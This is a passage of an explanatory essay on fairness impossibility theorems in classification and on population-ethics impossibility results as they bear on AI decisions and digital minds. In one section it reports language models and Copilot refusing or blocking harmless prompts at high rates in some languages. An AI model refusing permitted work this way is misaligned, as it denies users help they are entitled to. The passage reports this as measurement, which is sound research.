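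Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that high-risk ratings were equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were true. Among the 6,150 defendants in the data, all from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If PPVs and false negative rates were equal across the groups, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. The real gap was wider because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones.

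### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They set three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, people who have the outcome get the same average score in one group as in the other, and people who don't have the outcome also get the same average score across groups. A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

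The proof is short. Let y be the average score of people who have the outcome and x the average score of those who don't. Both are the same in the two groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to

x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y)

This gives x = 1 − y for a base rate of 0.5 and x = (1 − y)/4 for a base rate of 0.2. Both equations hold only if y is 1 and x is 0, so that everyone with the outcome scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same, and imperfect scores can satisfy them too.

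Other pairs of criteria also conflict when base rates differ. Statistical parity, a common legal and professional standard, requires a model to flag equal shares of each group. *Inherent Trade-Offs* shows that, with unequal base rates, this standard conflicts with calibration and also with the two conditions on average scores. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) examines how far base rates must diverge before statistical parity conflicts with equal error rates.

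### Equal base rates do not make a model fair

Equal base rates make the criteria compatible, but a particular model can still violate all of them. Suppose that half of each group defaults, and that the lender has poorer records on group 2 than on group 1. The model might have a PPV of 0.8 and error rates of 0.2 in group 1, but a PPV of 0.6 and error rates of 0.4 in group 2. This disparity comes from the quality of the data, which Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, distinguish from differences in base rates.

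The lender could fix this by collecting better records on group 2, or by making its decisions about group 1 worse. Deciding two thirds of group 1's applications by coin toss would make all three rates match group 2's. In the extreme case, giving everyone a score of 0.5 meets all three of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions but gives the lender no information about any applicant.

A recent test of language models shows the same gap between what is possible and what a model does. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) had four current models detect hate speech in 421 sentence templates, each filled in with seven target groups in turn, such as women, Muslims and immigrants. Of these templates, 325 are hateful whichever group they name, so every group has the same base rate, 77%. Across the whole benchmark, all four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their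 success rates on hateful and harmless sentences) above 0.95.

Even so, Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. The models' explanations suggest why. In 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed hate against women, its explanation described the statement as personal dislike or denied that it targeted a group, but cited protected status when the same sentence was about at least one other group. The gap remained when Wang and Song gave the models the benchmark's own definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic.

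### What measured base rates look like

Outside a constructed test, base rates are rarely equal. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, give them for a range of public data sets. For content moderation, the best figures come from Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, who had native speakers label a representative sample of tweets from one day in September 2022. The table combines these with the COMPAS data:

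| Setting | Outcome | Base rates | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida defendants | Reoffending | Black 51%, white 39% | 12 |
| Taiwanese borrowers | Default | Men 24.2%, women 20.9% | 3.3 |
| Bangladeshi patients | Diabetes | Women 90.1%, men 44.8% | 45.3 |
| Ukrainian school leavers | Maths exam result | Male 31.3%, female 30.9% | 0.3 |
| The same school leavers | Maths exam result | Rural 39.9%, urban 28.1% | 11.8 |
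| Twitter users | Hateful tweets | French 0.60%, Portuguese 0.11% | 0.5 |

Whether base rates are equal depends on which groups are compared. In the Ukrainian figures, base rates for the same exam are almost equal by sex but differ by nearly 12 points between town and country.

The diabetes figures come from only 520 people who answered a hospital's questionnaire. *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (2021), by contrast, uses diabetes as an example of a disease that is equally common in women and men. Both could be right, because the people who attend a hospital may differ from the general population. For a deployed model, the relevant base rate is the one among the people it assesses. But according to the same guide, 99% of breast cancer occurs in women, so the base rates for that disease are unlikely to be equal in any group of patients.

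### Rare outcomes

The base rates for French and Portuguese tweets differ little in absolute terms, but the odds, p/(1 − p), are more than five times as high in French. In Chouldechova's identity, the false positive rate is proportional to these odds when PPV and FNR are fixed. Suppose a hate speech detector had a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both languages. It would wrongly flag about 0.12% of harmless French tweets and 0.02% of harmless Portuguese ones. These rates differ by only a tenth of a percentage point, yet a harmless French tweet would be over five times as likely to be flagged. Whether the detector nearly satisfies the fairness criteria therefore depends on whether we measure the difference between the rates or their ratio.

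If the detector instead had the same error rates in both languages, with an FNR of 20% and an FPR of 0.1%, 83% of its French flags would be correct, but only 47% of its Portuguese ones.

Real detectors do much worse than this. Tonneau and colleagues found none that combined a high PPV with a low false negative rate, and GPT-5.1 caught most hateful tweets but with very low precision. This also rules out the theorem's other exception, perfect prediction. A detector with false positive and false negative rates of 4% would have a balanced accuracy of 0.96, about the same as the models Wang and Song tested. But on average only 0.29% of tweets are hateful, so just 7% of the detector's flags would be correct.

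Some languages have nearly equal base rates. Annotators found 76 hateful tweets in a sample of 30,000 in Arabic and 74 in a sample of the same size in German. But rates can differ between countries that share a language. In separate samples of 30,000 tweets from English-speaking countries, annotators found 52 hateful tweets in the United States, 51 in Nigeria and 167 in India. These country samples are less representative, because only about a quarter of users give a location.

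### Language models as filters and screeners

Evidence on chatbots is thinner. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of 142,808 conversations that users chose to share publicly, gives the share of user messages that two automatic detectors flag as toxic:

| Chatbot | OpenAI's moderation tool | Detoxify |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| Claude | 2.7% | 5.6% |
| ChatGPT | 2.8% | 4.1% |
| Gemini | 3.8% | 4.3% |
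| Grok | 4.0% | 5.2% |

Perplexity has the lowest rate on both detectors, so one filter for every chatbot would probably face unequal base rates. But the detectors rank the other chatbots differently. Claude has the second-lowest rate on one and the highest on the other, though its figures come from a small sample. In *WildChat* (2024), an earlier collection of ChatGPT conversations, Detoxify flagged 8.12% of user messages and OpenAI's tool flagged 6.05%, but both flagged only 3.73%. All these figures depend on the accuracy of the classifiers. They also compare products, while fairness criteria usually compare groups of people.

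There is more evidence on errors than on base rates. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test in South Asian languages, an older Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi, while Grok 3 and GPT-4o refused harmless prompts least often. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) found that Microsoft's Copilot blocked election questions most often in English and only 28% of the time in Dutch. A false positive rate counts only harmless prompts, so even if harmful prompts were equally common in every language, that would not by itself make these refusal rates equal.

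In hiring, employers seldom know which rejected applicants would have done the job well, so researchers construct test cases. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) uses pairs of candidates in which one is better qualified by design, and checks whether the model makes more mistakes in favour of one group. *PopResume* (2026) generates résumés from American population statistics, then separates disparities due to job qualifications from those due to proxies for race or sex. Such tests can reveal biased errors, but the base rate in actual use depends on who applies for each job and can change from one vacancy to the next.

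### When the recorded rates are wrong

All these comparisons assume the recorded outcomes are correct. Label bias means the records are wrong more often, or in a different direction, for one group than for another.

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, and 200 people in each group break a platform's rules. Reviewers record every violation in group 1 but only half of those in group 2. The recorded base rates are 20% and 10%, although both true rates are 20%. A model that flagged exactly the people who broke the rules would appear to have a PPV of 100% in group 1 and 50% in group 2, so an auditor using these records would wrongly conclude that the model was biased against group 2.

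Label bias can also hide a real difference in base rates. If 400 people in group 2 broke the rules and reviewers recorded only half of them, both groups would have a recorded base rate of 20%. A model that reproduced the records exactly would pass every fairness test while missing half of group 2's violations.

In moderation, there is good evidence that recorded base rates depend partly on which annotators a developer hires. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews work by Sap and colleagues, who found that tweets with features of African American English were more likely to be labeled toxic in widely used hate speech data sets. Annotators called a tweet offensive less often when researchers told them its likely dialect, which suggests that part of the gap came from the annotators. A later study by Sap's group found that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs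 were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

Models trained on such labels reproduce the problem. Sap and colleagues found that these models were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets. All five predicted abuse at substantially higher rates for tweets in African American English than for those in Standard American English.

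Language models that produce labels can introduce bias. If a platform used Hy4 to measure hate speech, and it behaved as it did in Wang and Song's test, it would detect about 83 fewer of every 1,000 hateful statements about women than about other groups. Even the careful figures for Twitter are somewhat uncertain. A different team labelled each language, and annotators agreed only moderately, so some of the variation between languages could reflect differences in how the teams understood the policy.

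COMPAS has a similar weakness because it predicts future arrests. If police were more likely to arrest members of one group for the same conduct, the recorded base rates would differ by more than the true ones.

A developer who distrusts the records may assume that the true rates are equal. *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* calls this worldview "we're all equal" and recommends statistical parity to those who hold it. The assumption is reasonable if the recorded difference comes from how the data was collected. It is less clearly reasonable if unequal schooling has produced a real difference in exam results. A college may have good moral reasons to offset that injustice, but the fairness criteria still conflict because the results still differ.

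### Changing the data or changing behaviour

A developer can easily make base rates equal in the training data by dropping or repeating some examples, but this doesn't change the base rates among the people the model later assesses. Suppose the lender rebalances its records so that half the people in each group are defaulters, and trains a model with error rates of 0.2 in both groups. On the rebalanced data, the PPV is 0.8 in both groups and every criterion holds. When the model is used, only a fifth of group 2 default, so the PPV for that group drops to 0.5.

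When Sariola and colleagues equalised base rates in hiring data, their classifiers seemed unbiased by the usual measures. The data came from an audit study of age discrimination, which controls for other differences between applicants, so the researchers could also correct for label bias. But a disparity of about 10% remained, according to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026). *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) also reports that the measured discrimination reversed direction in some conditions.

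Base rates in the world can change if people respond to how an institution treats them. Penn and Patty study outcomes people can choose, such as whether to comply with a regulation. Their method first adds randomness to a classifier's decisions until its error rates are equal across groups. It then changes the rewards or penalties attached to each decision until both groups comply at the same rate, which makes their base rates equal. Since the error rates are also equal, the groups have equal positive predictive values (PPVs).

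The drawback is that the same decision may have different consequences for different people. If compliance is harder for one group, an agency might have to fine its members more for the same classification. Penn and Patty note that societies already accept some such differences, such as fines that rise with income, and they identify cases where the consequences can also be equal. But the method does not work for outcomes that people do not control, such as most diseases.

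### One model in many settings

A developer who builds a model for one lender can at least measure the two relevant base rates, but a general-purpose model has no such fixed setting. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) argues that nobody can make a general-purpose model fair in every context, because each combination of population and use has its own requirements. To rely on equal base rates, the developer would need them in every combination. For example, equal loan default rates between groups in Taiwan would not reconcile the fairness criteria for a clinic in Bangladesh that used the same model for diagnosis.

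Equality between large groups does not guarantee equality between the smaller groups within them. Here are the base rates for four equally large groups:

| | Ethnic group A | Ethnic group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Men | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Both | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Base rates can be equal between the sexes and between ethnic groups A and B even when women in group B have three times the base rate of women in group A. Bell and colleagues prove that the largest gap between intersecting groups like these is never smaller than the largest gap on either attribute alone.

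### How much inequality is harmless?

Bell and colleagues argue that the impossibility theorem matters less than it seems, because practitioners rarely need exact equality. Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved that nearly satisfying their conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, but they did not show how closely the conditions can be met in practice. As with near-single-peaked electorates, that depends on more than how far a case departs from the exact restriction.

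The calculation is simplest when the criteria are equal error rates and equal accuracy. A model's accuracy is (1 − FNR)p + (1 − FPR)(1 − p). If two groups have the same error rates, their accuracy differs by the base rate gap multiplied by the difference between FNR and FPR. Now suppose that each of the three rates may differ between groups by a margin γ, and that the base rates differ by ε. Some model can then satisfy all three criteria whenever FNR and FPR are within 2γ/ε of each other. If 2γ is no larger than ε, the share of all combinations of FNR and FPR that qualify is

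4γ/ε − 4γ²/ε²

With a margin of 5 percentage points, this is 75% when base rates differ by 20 points and 100% when they differ by 10 points.

PPV is harder to equalise than accuracy, especially when base rates are low. If the FPR and FNR are both 20% in each group, base rates of 40% and 50% give PPVs of 73% and 80%. Lowering the first group's FPR to 17% raises its PPV to 76%, so the groups are then within 5 points of each other on FPR, FNR and PPV. Base rates of 10% and 20% are also 10 points apart, but with the original error rates they give PPVs of 31% and 50%. Even if both error rates in the first group fell by 5 points, its PPV would reach only 39%.

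Bell and colleagues counted by computer the feasible combinations of FPR, FNR and PPV, in steps of one percentage point. Across all pairs of base rates, the count rose from 3,640 with no margin to 199,314 with a margin of 10 points. Feasible combinations were most common when both base rates were near 50%.

They then looked at 32 cases from five real data sets, each pairing a predicted outcome with an attribute such as sex or race. For each case, an optimisation program searched for a list of people to select that kept FPR, FNR and PPV nearly equal across groups. To imitate an imperfect model, 30% of the people on each list had to be false positives. The program found a suitable list in 29 of the 32 cases, though often only for certain list lengths:

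| Case | Overall base rate | Largest gap in points | Share of people selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default by sex, Taiwan | 22% | 3.3 | Any length tested |
| Commuting time by race, United States | 54% | 20.6 | 5–55% |
| Diabetes by sex, Bangladesh | 62% | 45.3 | 5–10% |
| Ukrainian language exam by sex | 7% | 6.4 | None |
| German exam, rural and urban, Ukraine | 11% | 18.4 | None |

Bell and colleagues conclude that a margin of 5 points is often enough when base rates differ by up to 10 points, and sometimes when they differ by 20. They are unsure how far those figures generalise. In the Ukrainian language exam, where the outcome was uncommon, a gap of 6.4 points was too large, and uses such as moderation may face the same problem.

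The experiment is also limited because the program knew everyone's true outcome when it chose the lists, whereas a real model has to predict outcomes from other information. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) takes the result to mean that many approximately fair models exist. That is true in the sense that some rule would select the people on the list, but a developer may be unable to find that rule from the available data. Bell and colleagues leave open how to find such a model.

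Some of the successful lists would also be of little use. In the diabetes case, a list can include at most 10% of patients, and only 70% of those listed have diabetes. Since 62% of all patients have diabetes, the list misses at least 89% of those who have it. Equal false negative rates are easy to achieve when a model misses nearly everyone with the disease in both groups, but they do patients little good.

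*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) also shows that when developers make data fairer, a larger difference in base rates between groups means giving up more fairness to keep the same amount of predictive information. If base rates differ at all, removing all information about group membership, both overall and among people with the same outcome, leaves no predictive information.

### Systems that classify no one

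Equal base rates are irrelevant when a system doesn't classify people, or what they write, as having or lacking some property. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* mentions drafting emails, answering general questions and developing software among the common uses of language models. A model that edits an email makes no prediction about its author, so there are no base rates or false positives to compare. It could still give worse help to people who write in a particular dialect, but Chouldechova's identity doesn't prevent a developer from improving that help.

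Most people use such models through products that also screen requests with a classifier for harmful content. If someone asks for spelling corrections to a harmless email and the classifier blocks it because it misclassifies their dialect as abuse, that person is affected by a false positive.

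## What does a fixed population settle in ethics, and do AI decisions leave it fixed?

The restriction in population ethics, unlike equal base rates, concerns the choice itself, specifically whether it changes who will exist or how many people will exist.

### Three kinds of choice

The philosopher Derek Parfit sorted choices into three kinds by asking whether the same people would exist in every outcome and, if not, whether the same number would. *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (Parfit 2017) gives an example of each. In all three, a child would grow up to die of a disease at forty, after a life well worth living.

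- Same people: Ruth is pregnant, and a painless treatment would let the child she is carrying live to eighty.
- Same number: if Clare conceives now, her child will have the disease. If she waits two months, she will conceive a different child, who will live to eighty.
- Different number: any child Sarah conceives will have the disease, so she must choose between having such a child and having none.

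Only Ruth's choice leaves the population fixed in the strict sense. But the impossibility theorems of population ethics rely on comparisons between populations of different sizes, so they don't apply to Clare's choice either.

### Why rival views agree when numbers are equal

These theorems are about welfare, meaning how well a life goes for the person living it. Positive numbers stand for lives worth living and negative numbers for lives worse than nothing. The total view ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, and the average view ranks them by that sum divided by the number of people. A critical-level view subtracts a fixed amount, c, from each person's welfare before adding, so an extra life improves the outcome only if its welfare is above c.

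If n people have a total welfare of T, the three views score the outcome as T, T/n and T − cn. When n is the same in every option, dividing by n or subtracting cn cannot change the order, so the views always agree. When n varies, they can disagree completely:

| Population | Total | Average | Critical level of 0.5 | Critical level of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people at welfare 10 | 100 | 10 | 95 | 80 |
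| 10 people at welfare 8 | 80 | 8 | 75 | 60 |
| 200 people at welfare 1 | 200 | 1 | 100 | −200 |

The first population ranks above the second in every column. The third ranks highest on the total view and lowest on the average view. On critical-level views, it ranks above the first only if c is below about 0.53.

The total view ranks the 200 people higher, which leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. For example, the total view ranks ten billion people at welfare 100 below any population of more than a trillion at welfare 1.

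The average view avoids this but leads to what philosophers call the sadistic conclusion. If ten people each have a welfare of 100, adding one tortured person at −100 lowers the average to 82, while adding 90 people at welfare 10 lowers it to 19. On this view, adding the tortured person is therefore better.

### One of Arrhenius's theorems

The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that every possible view has some such problem. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, describes the simplest of his theorems, which has four conditions:

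| Condition | Requirement | Sizes compared |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian dominance | If two populations are the same size and everyone in one has the same welfare, higher than anyone's in the other, that one is better | Same |
| Inequality aversion | For any well-off group there is a larger, worse-off group such that giving everyone in both some chosen level in between would be at least as good | Same |
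| Dominance addition | Raising everyone's welfare and adding people with positive welfare does not make an outcome worse | Different |
| Quality | Some equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare | Different |

Suppose that ten people at welfare 100 are a population of the kind that the quality condition describes. The other conditions lead away from it in three steps:

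1. Raise the ten people to 101 and add 990 people at welfare 1. By dominance addition, this is no worse.
2. Give all 1,000 people a welfare of 2, which leaves the total unchanged at 2,000. By inequality aversion, this is at least as good. (If the condition requires more than 990 extra people, the same steps work with a larger number.)
3. Raise all 1,000 people to welfare 3. By egalitarian dominance, this is better.

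So 1,000 people at welfare 3 are better than ten people at welfare 100, which contradicts the quality condition.

If every option contains the same number of people, neither the first step nor the final comparison can arise. The two same-size conditions are compatible, since the total view meets both. When population sizes differ, the total view violates quality, and the average view violates dominance addition because the first step lowers the average from 100 to 2.

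Some philosophers accept the repugnant conclusion and so reject the quality condition. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius 2011) therefore proves a theorem with a weaker condition, which rules out only a much worse conclusion in which the larger population also contains people with terrible lives. Only two of the theorem's five conditions compare populations of different sizes. Arrhenius also considers giving up the assumption that "at least as good as" is transitive, but replies that the theorems can then be restated in terms of what we ought to do, and that every available action is wrong in the resulting situation.

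In *Postscript*, Parfit (2004) hoped for a way of "quarantining" the impossibility within different-number choices, so that it would not undermine theories about same-people and same-number choices.

### Priority to the worse off

Even in a fixed population, adding up welfare requires comparing one person's welfare with another's. Arrhenius points out that without such comparisons, problems like Arrow's arise at any population size.

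With comparisons, people can still disagree about how much priority the worse off should have. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, contrast utilitarianism, which gives them none, with leximin, which gives them absolute priority. Leximin compares the worst-off person in each outcome, then the second worst-off if there is a tie, and so on. A view between the two might add up the square roots of people's welfare, so that a gain counts for more when it goes to someone with less. The three views each choose a different outcome for the same two people:

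| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 | Sum | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 25 | 26 | 6.0 |
| Y | 9 | 16 | 25 | 7.0 |
| Z | 10 | 10 | 20 | 6.3 |

X is best according to utilitarianism, Y according to the square-root view and Z according to leximin. The total, average and critical-level views all rank X first, so their agreement doesn't settle this dispute.

### Many small gains against one large loss

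Sakamoto (2025), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, quotes an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room, where he is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup broadcast for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him at once, however many millions are watching. On the other hand, it seems wrong to let one person's small loss stand in the way of large gains for many others. These two principles express both thoughts, with numbers chosen for illustration:

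- Non-aggregation: it is at least as good to give 10 units of welfare to one very poor person, even if any number of well-off people lose 1 unit each.
- Aggregation: it is at least as good to give 5 units each to 100 people, even if one person loses 2.

In a population of six poor people at welfare 20 and 3,600 well-off people at 100, applying the first principle once for each poor person raises the poor to 30 and lowers the others to 94. The second principle then allows 36 transfers, in which each poor person loses 2 units six times and each well-off person gains 5 units once. The poor end up at 18 and the others at 99. Each step was acceptable, but everyone is now worse off than at the start, which violates weak Pareto. Sakamoto proves that principles of this form conflict whatever numbers we choose. Fixing the population does not prevent the conflict, because the same people are present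 throughout.

Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden found an earlier version of this conflict in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010). They used a weaker aggregation principle but added replication invariance, which requires the ranking of two outcomes to stay the same if each person in both is replaced by the same number of identical copies. They showed that anyone who accepts replication invariance and denies that tiny gains to the well-off can justify a much larger loss for the worst-off person must give full priority to the worst off. Even a tiny gain to the worst off would then justify a substantial sacrifice by any number of others.

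Replication invariance links judgements about populations of different sizes, so it imposes no constraint when population size is fixed. Sakamoto's escape from the impossibility result depends on dropping it. He proposes that gains to others should outweigh one person's small loss only when a large enough share of the population gains. In the example, each transfer benefits 100 of 3,606 people, less than 3%, so a threshold of one half would block it. A fixed population size makes this compromise possible, but we would still have to choose the threshold.

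### The same number of different people

If Clare conceives now, her child will die at forty but will have a life worth living. That child would not exist if she waited, so conceiving now is not worse for the child. Most people think Clare should wait, yet it is hard to say whom she would wrong if she didn't. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit uses two medical programmes to test the problem. Only one can receive funding. The first would treat pregnant women for a condition that disables the children they are carrying. The second would warn women with a different condition to wait two months before conceiving. Each would lead to 1,000 more children a year being born without the disability. Cancelling the first programme would be worse for 1,000 particular children, but cancelling the second would be worse for no child, because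 the children born with the disability would otherwise never have existed.

On the total, average and critical-level views, the two programmes are equally good, and Parfit agrees. On a strict person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, so only the first programme benefits the children. Others hold that the second programme matters too, but less. If the second programme would help 1,100 children instead of 1,000, Parfit would fund it, but someone who gives it less weight might still prefer the first. Requiring exactly the same people in every outcome would avoid this dispute, but it would exclude far more choices.

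### Infinite populations

Infinite populations cause problems even when the same people exist in both outcomes. One example has a person for every whole number, positive, negative and zero. In one outcome, everyone from person 1 upwards has a welfare of 1 and everyone else has 0. The other outcome is the same except that person 0 also has 1.

The second outcome is better for person 0 and worse for nobody, so it seems better. But giving everyone in the first outcome the welfare of the next-numbered person produces the second outcome. If it doesn't matter who has which level of welfare, the two are equally good. These two principles never conflict in a finite population.

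Parfit compares different-number choices to cases involving infinite quantities. He argues that the difficulty of infinite cases does not undermine our confidence in theories that work for finite ones. But separating the cases this way helps only if we know whether we face a different-number choice.

### From one answer to a widely used system

When an AI system explains a tax form or corrects a spreadsheet, it usually has no foreseeable effect on how many people will exist. Parfit thinks we can justifiably ignore unpredictable effects on the number of people. Effects on who exists are easier to predict, because a child conceived at a different time would in fact be a different child. He notes that a British miners' strike in 1974 made television close down an hour early, which changed the timing of thousands of conceptions. Such effects spread over time, and Parfit argues that two centuries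 after a choice between two energy policies, there would probably be nobody alive who would have been born under both. He asks how many of us could truly claim that we would have been born even if railways had never been invented.

The same reasoning applies to a widely used AI system. Suppose 100 million people use an assistant one evening, and one in 10,000 of them, or 10,000 people, conceives a child that day. If a new feature keeps users up a few minutes longer, it could change which children thousands of them have. A choice about such a feature would therefore leave fixed only the part of the population already conceived.

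The number of people may still be nearly equal, which is often enough for the total and average views to agree. Suppose one policy leads to 1,010,000 people with an average welfare of 50, and another to 1,000,000 people with an average of 51. The totals are 50.5 million and 51 million, so the second policy is better on both views. If the second policy's average were 50.2, its total would be 50.2 million and the views would disagree. When average welfare is positive, a 1% difference in population size can cause disagreement only if the averages differ by less than 1%.

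### Health, climate and catastrophe

Some decisions predictably change how many people will exist. Eckersley's examples include software that helps a health service allocate doctors' time, laboratory tests and money. Such software has to weigh patients' life spans, quality of life and fertility against one another. Britain's National Health Service measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which weight each year of life by its quality.

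Suppose a budget could pay either for fertility treatment that leads to 20 births, with 70 good years for each child, or for operations that give 1,000 patients one good year each. If the children's lives count, the treatment produces 1,400 QALYs and the operations 1,000. If only benefits to existing people count, the operations are better unless the treatment is worth at least 1,000 QALYs to the parents. Software that maximises QALYs can't rank the two options without a rule on whether the children's lives count.

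Views in population ethics can agree on the best option even when the options lead to different numbers of people. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics* notes that climate policies affect how many people will live, who they are and how well they live, but that the same policy might still be best on every view. A developer can check for such agreement by ranking the available options under several views.

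Decisions about catastrophic risk are much less likely to pass that check. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers when to launch AI far more capable than people, and counts only the interests of those already alive. In his simplest model, they have an average of 40 years left without it and 1,400 years with it, because it would conquer ageing. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

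(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. Bostrom sets aside the impersonal perspective, which also counts people who may never exist. He cites his earlier work showing that even very long delays can be best from that perspective if they make human extinction less likely.

Leaving out future people does not settle the question even for the present population. A launch certain to kill 96% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each would also pass the test, because the average would be 56 years. Many people would reject that launch because of how it weighs some people's gains against others' losses, which is a problem within a fixed population.

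### Should an AI objective rank every outcome?

Eckersley argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have an objective that ranks every outcome. Such a ranking must violate at least one condition in each of Arrhenius's theorems, and he thinks it would be irresponsible to choose which condition to violate while people disagree so much about which to give up.

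Against the objection that present systems make only small changes to the world, Eckersley argues that the same tensions already arise, with lower stakes, in decisions by bureaucracies and the software that supports them. This argument holds for the fertility budget. It is less convincing for decisions such as how to divide a fixed supply of medicine among existing patients, where the number of people hardly changes and the theorems don't apply.

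He also warns that people who approve decisions one at a time can end up with a bad result. The proof above shows how this could happen to a system that is only allowed to choose between options with the same population. Only the first of the proof's three steps changes the number of people. If somebody else took that step, the system could take the next two without breaking its rule, and the original ten people would go from excellent lives to poor ones.

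Learning an objective from human feedback does not avoid the theorems either. If people's judgements support all four conditions, their comparisons will contain the same contradiction, and any ranking fitted to those comparisons must override some of them. Eckersley adds that pooling existing people's preferences may build in a person-affecting view. Future people cannot act as annotators, so their interests count only to the extent that present people care about them.

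His own proposal is to make the objective uncertain. One version lets the system leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. At least two pairs in Arrhenius's cycle must be left unranked, because if only one were, the other comparisons would together imply a ranking for it.

In the other version, the system assigns probabilities to different complete rankings. Each ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of violating them add up to at least 100%, and at least one condition has at least a 25% chance of being violated. For a cycle of n conditions, that minimum is 1/n. The minimum doesn't apply when all options have the same number of people, because there is no cycle.

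An uncertain system still has to choose what to do. Eckersley suggests several options, including doing nothing, asking a person or choosing at random, and admits that none is ideal. Doing nothing can also affect who exists. For example, a clinic that delays a decision about fertility treatment may prevent births.

### Creating and copying digital minds

An AI system could also change the population by adding to it directly. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, discuss machine minds whose interests would matter morally in their own right. Such minds could be copied as quickly as other software, so their population could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population does over centuries. They could also need far fewer resources. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would provide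 120 times as many months of life. The total view would then strongly favour digital minds, unless their lives were much worse than ours.

It is not always clear whether copying an AI adds anyone to the population. Shulman and Bostrom note that an exact copy might be a new person or another instance of the same one. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller 2026) gives the example of one model, on one cluster of chips, that provides conversation for a hundred virtual friends. Shiller chooses to count the friends that users see, which gives a hundred, but counting models would give one. An operator who starts another hundred conversations therefore doubles the population or leaves it unchanged, depending on which we count.

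Shiller estimates that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though these figures are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. He defines digital minds by observable traits such as stable goals, personality and the ability to learn, and leaves open whether they are conscious. His figures therefore include any system that might look like a candidate for moral concern, and far fewer systems might deserve it.

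Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, use a stricter definition of digital minds, which requires subjective experience. They surveyed 67 experts, whose median estimates were a 90% probability that such minds are possible in principle and a 20% probability that one would be created by 2030. The experts also expected the minds' combined capacity for welfare to match that of a billion humans within five years of the first one's creation. They disagreed about whether the minds' lives would be good or bad overall, and they expected wide public disagreement about whether such minds exist at all. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important.

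Whether the domain restriction holds depends partly on whether software can have interests. Someone who thinks it cannot will say that running a million copies of a model leaves the population fixed, while someone who thinks each copy is a person will see one of the largest population changes in history. Counting the running programs cannot settle which of them belong in the population, whereas better records can show whether two groups have equal base rates.

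*Eigenism* (2026) proposes an ethics for both humans and AI that limits how much value large numbers of people can add. A person's value depends partly on how much distinctive information they carry about a community. If a community of N people gains M barely happy strangers who have no distinctive ties to it, their total contribution is proportional to M/(N + M), which never exceeds 1. In a community of 1,000, a million strangers contribute 0.999 of the maximum, and a billion add almost nothing more. This avoids the repugnant conclusion, but it makes the value of a life depend on how many similar lives there are. If the same discount applied to suffering, torturing a billion identical minds would be hardly worse than torturing a million.

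A person-affecting view might imply that we have no duty to create digital minds, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that once the minds exist, their interests count under it too. A basic income that went wherever it did the most good might then pay for a year of a digital mind's life instead of a day of a human's. This is the same conflict over priority and aggregation, but within a fixed population.

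Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise that gives 99.99% of resources to digital minds and 0.01% to humans. On the total view, this would be nearly as good as giving the digital minds everything. Humans might find it at least 90% as desirable as keeping everything themselves, because digital minds would make the world much richer.

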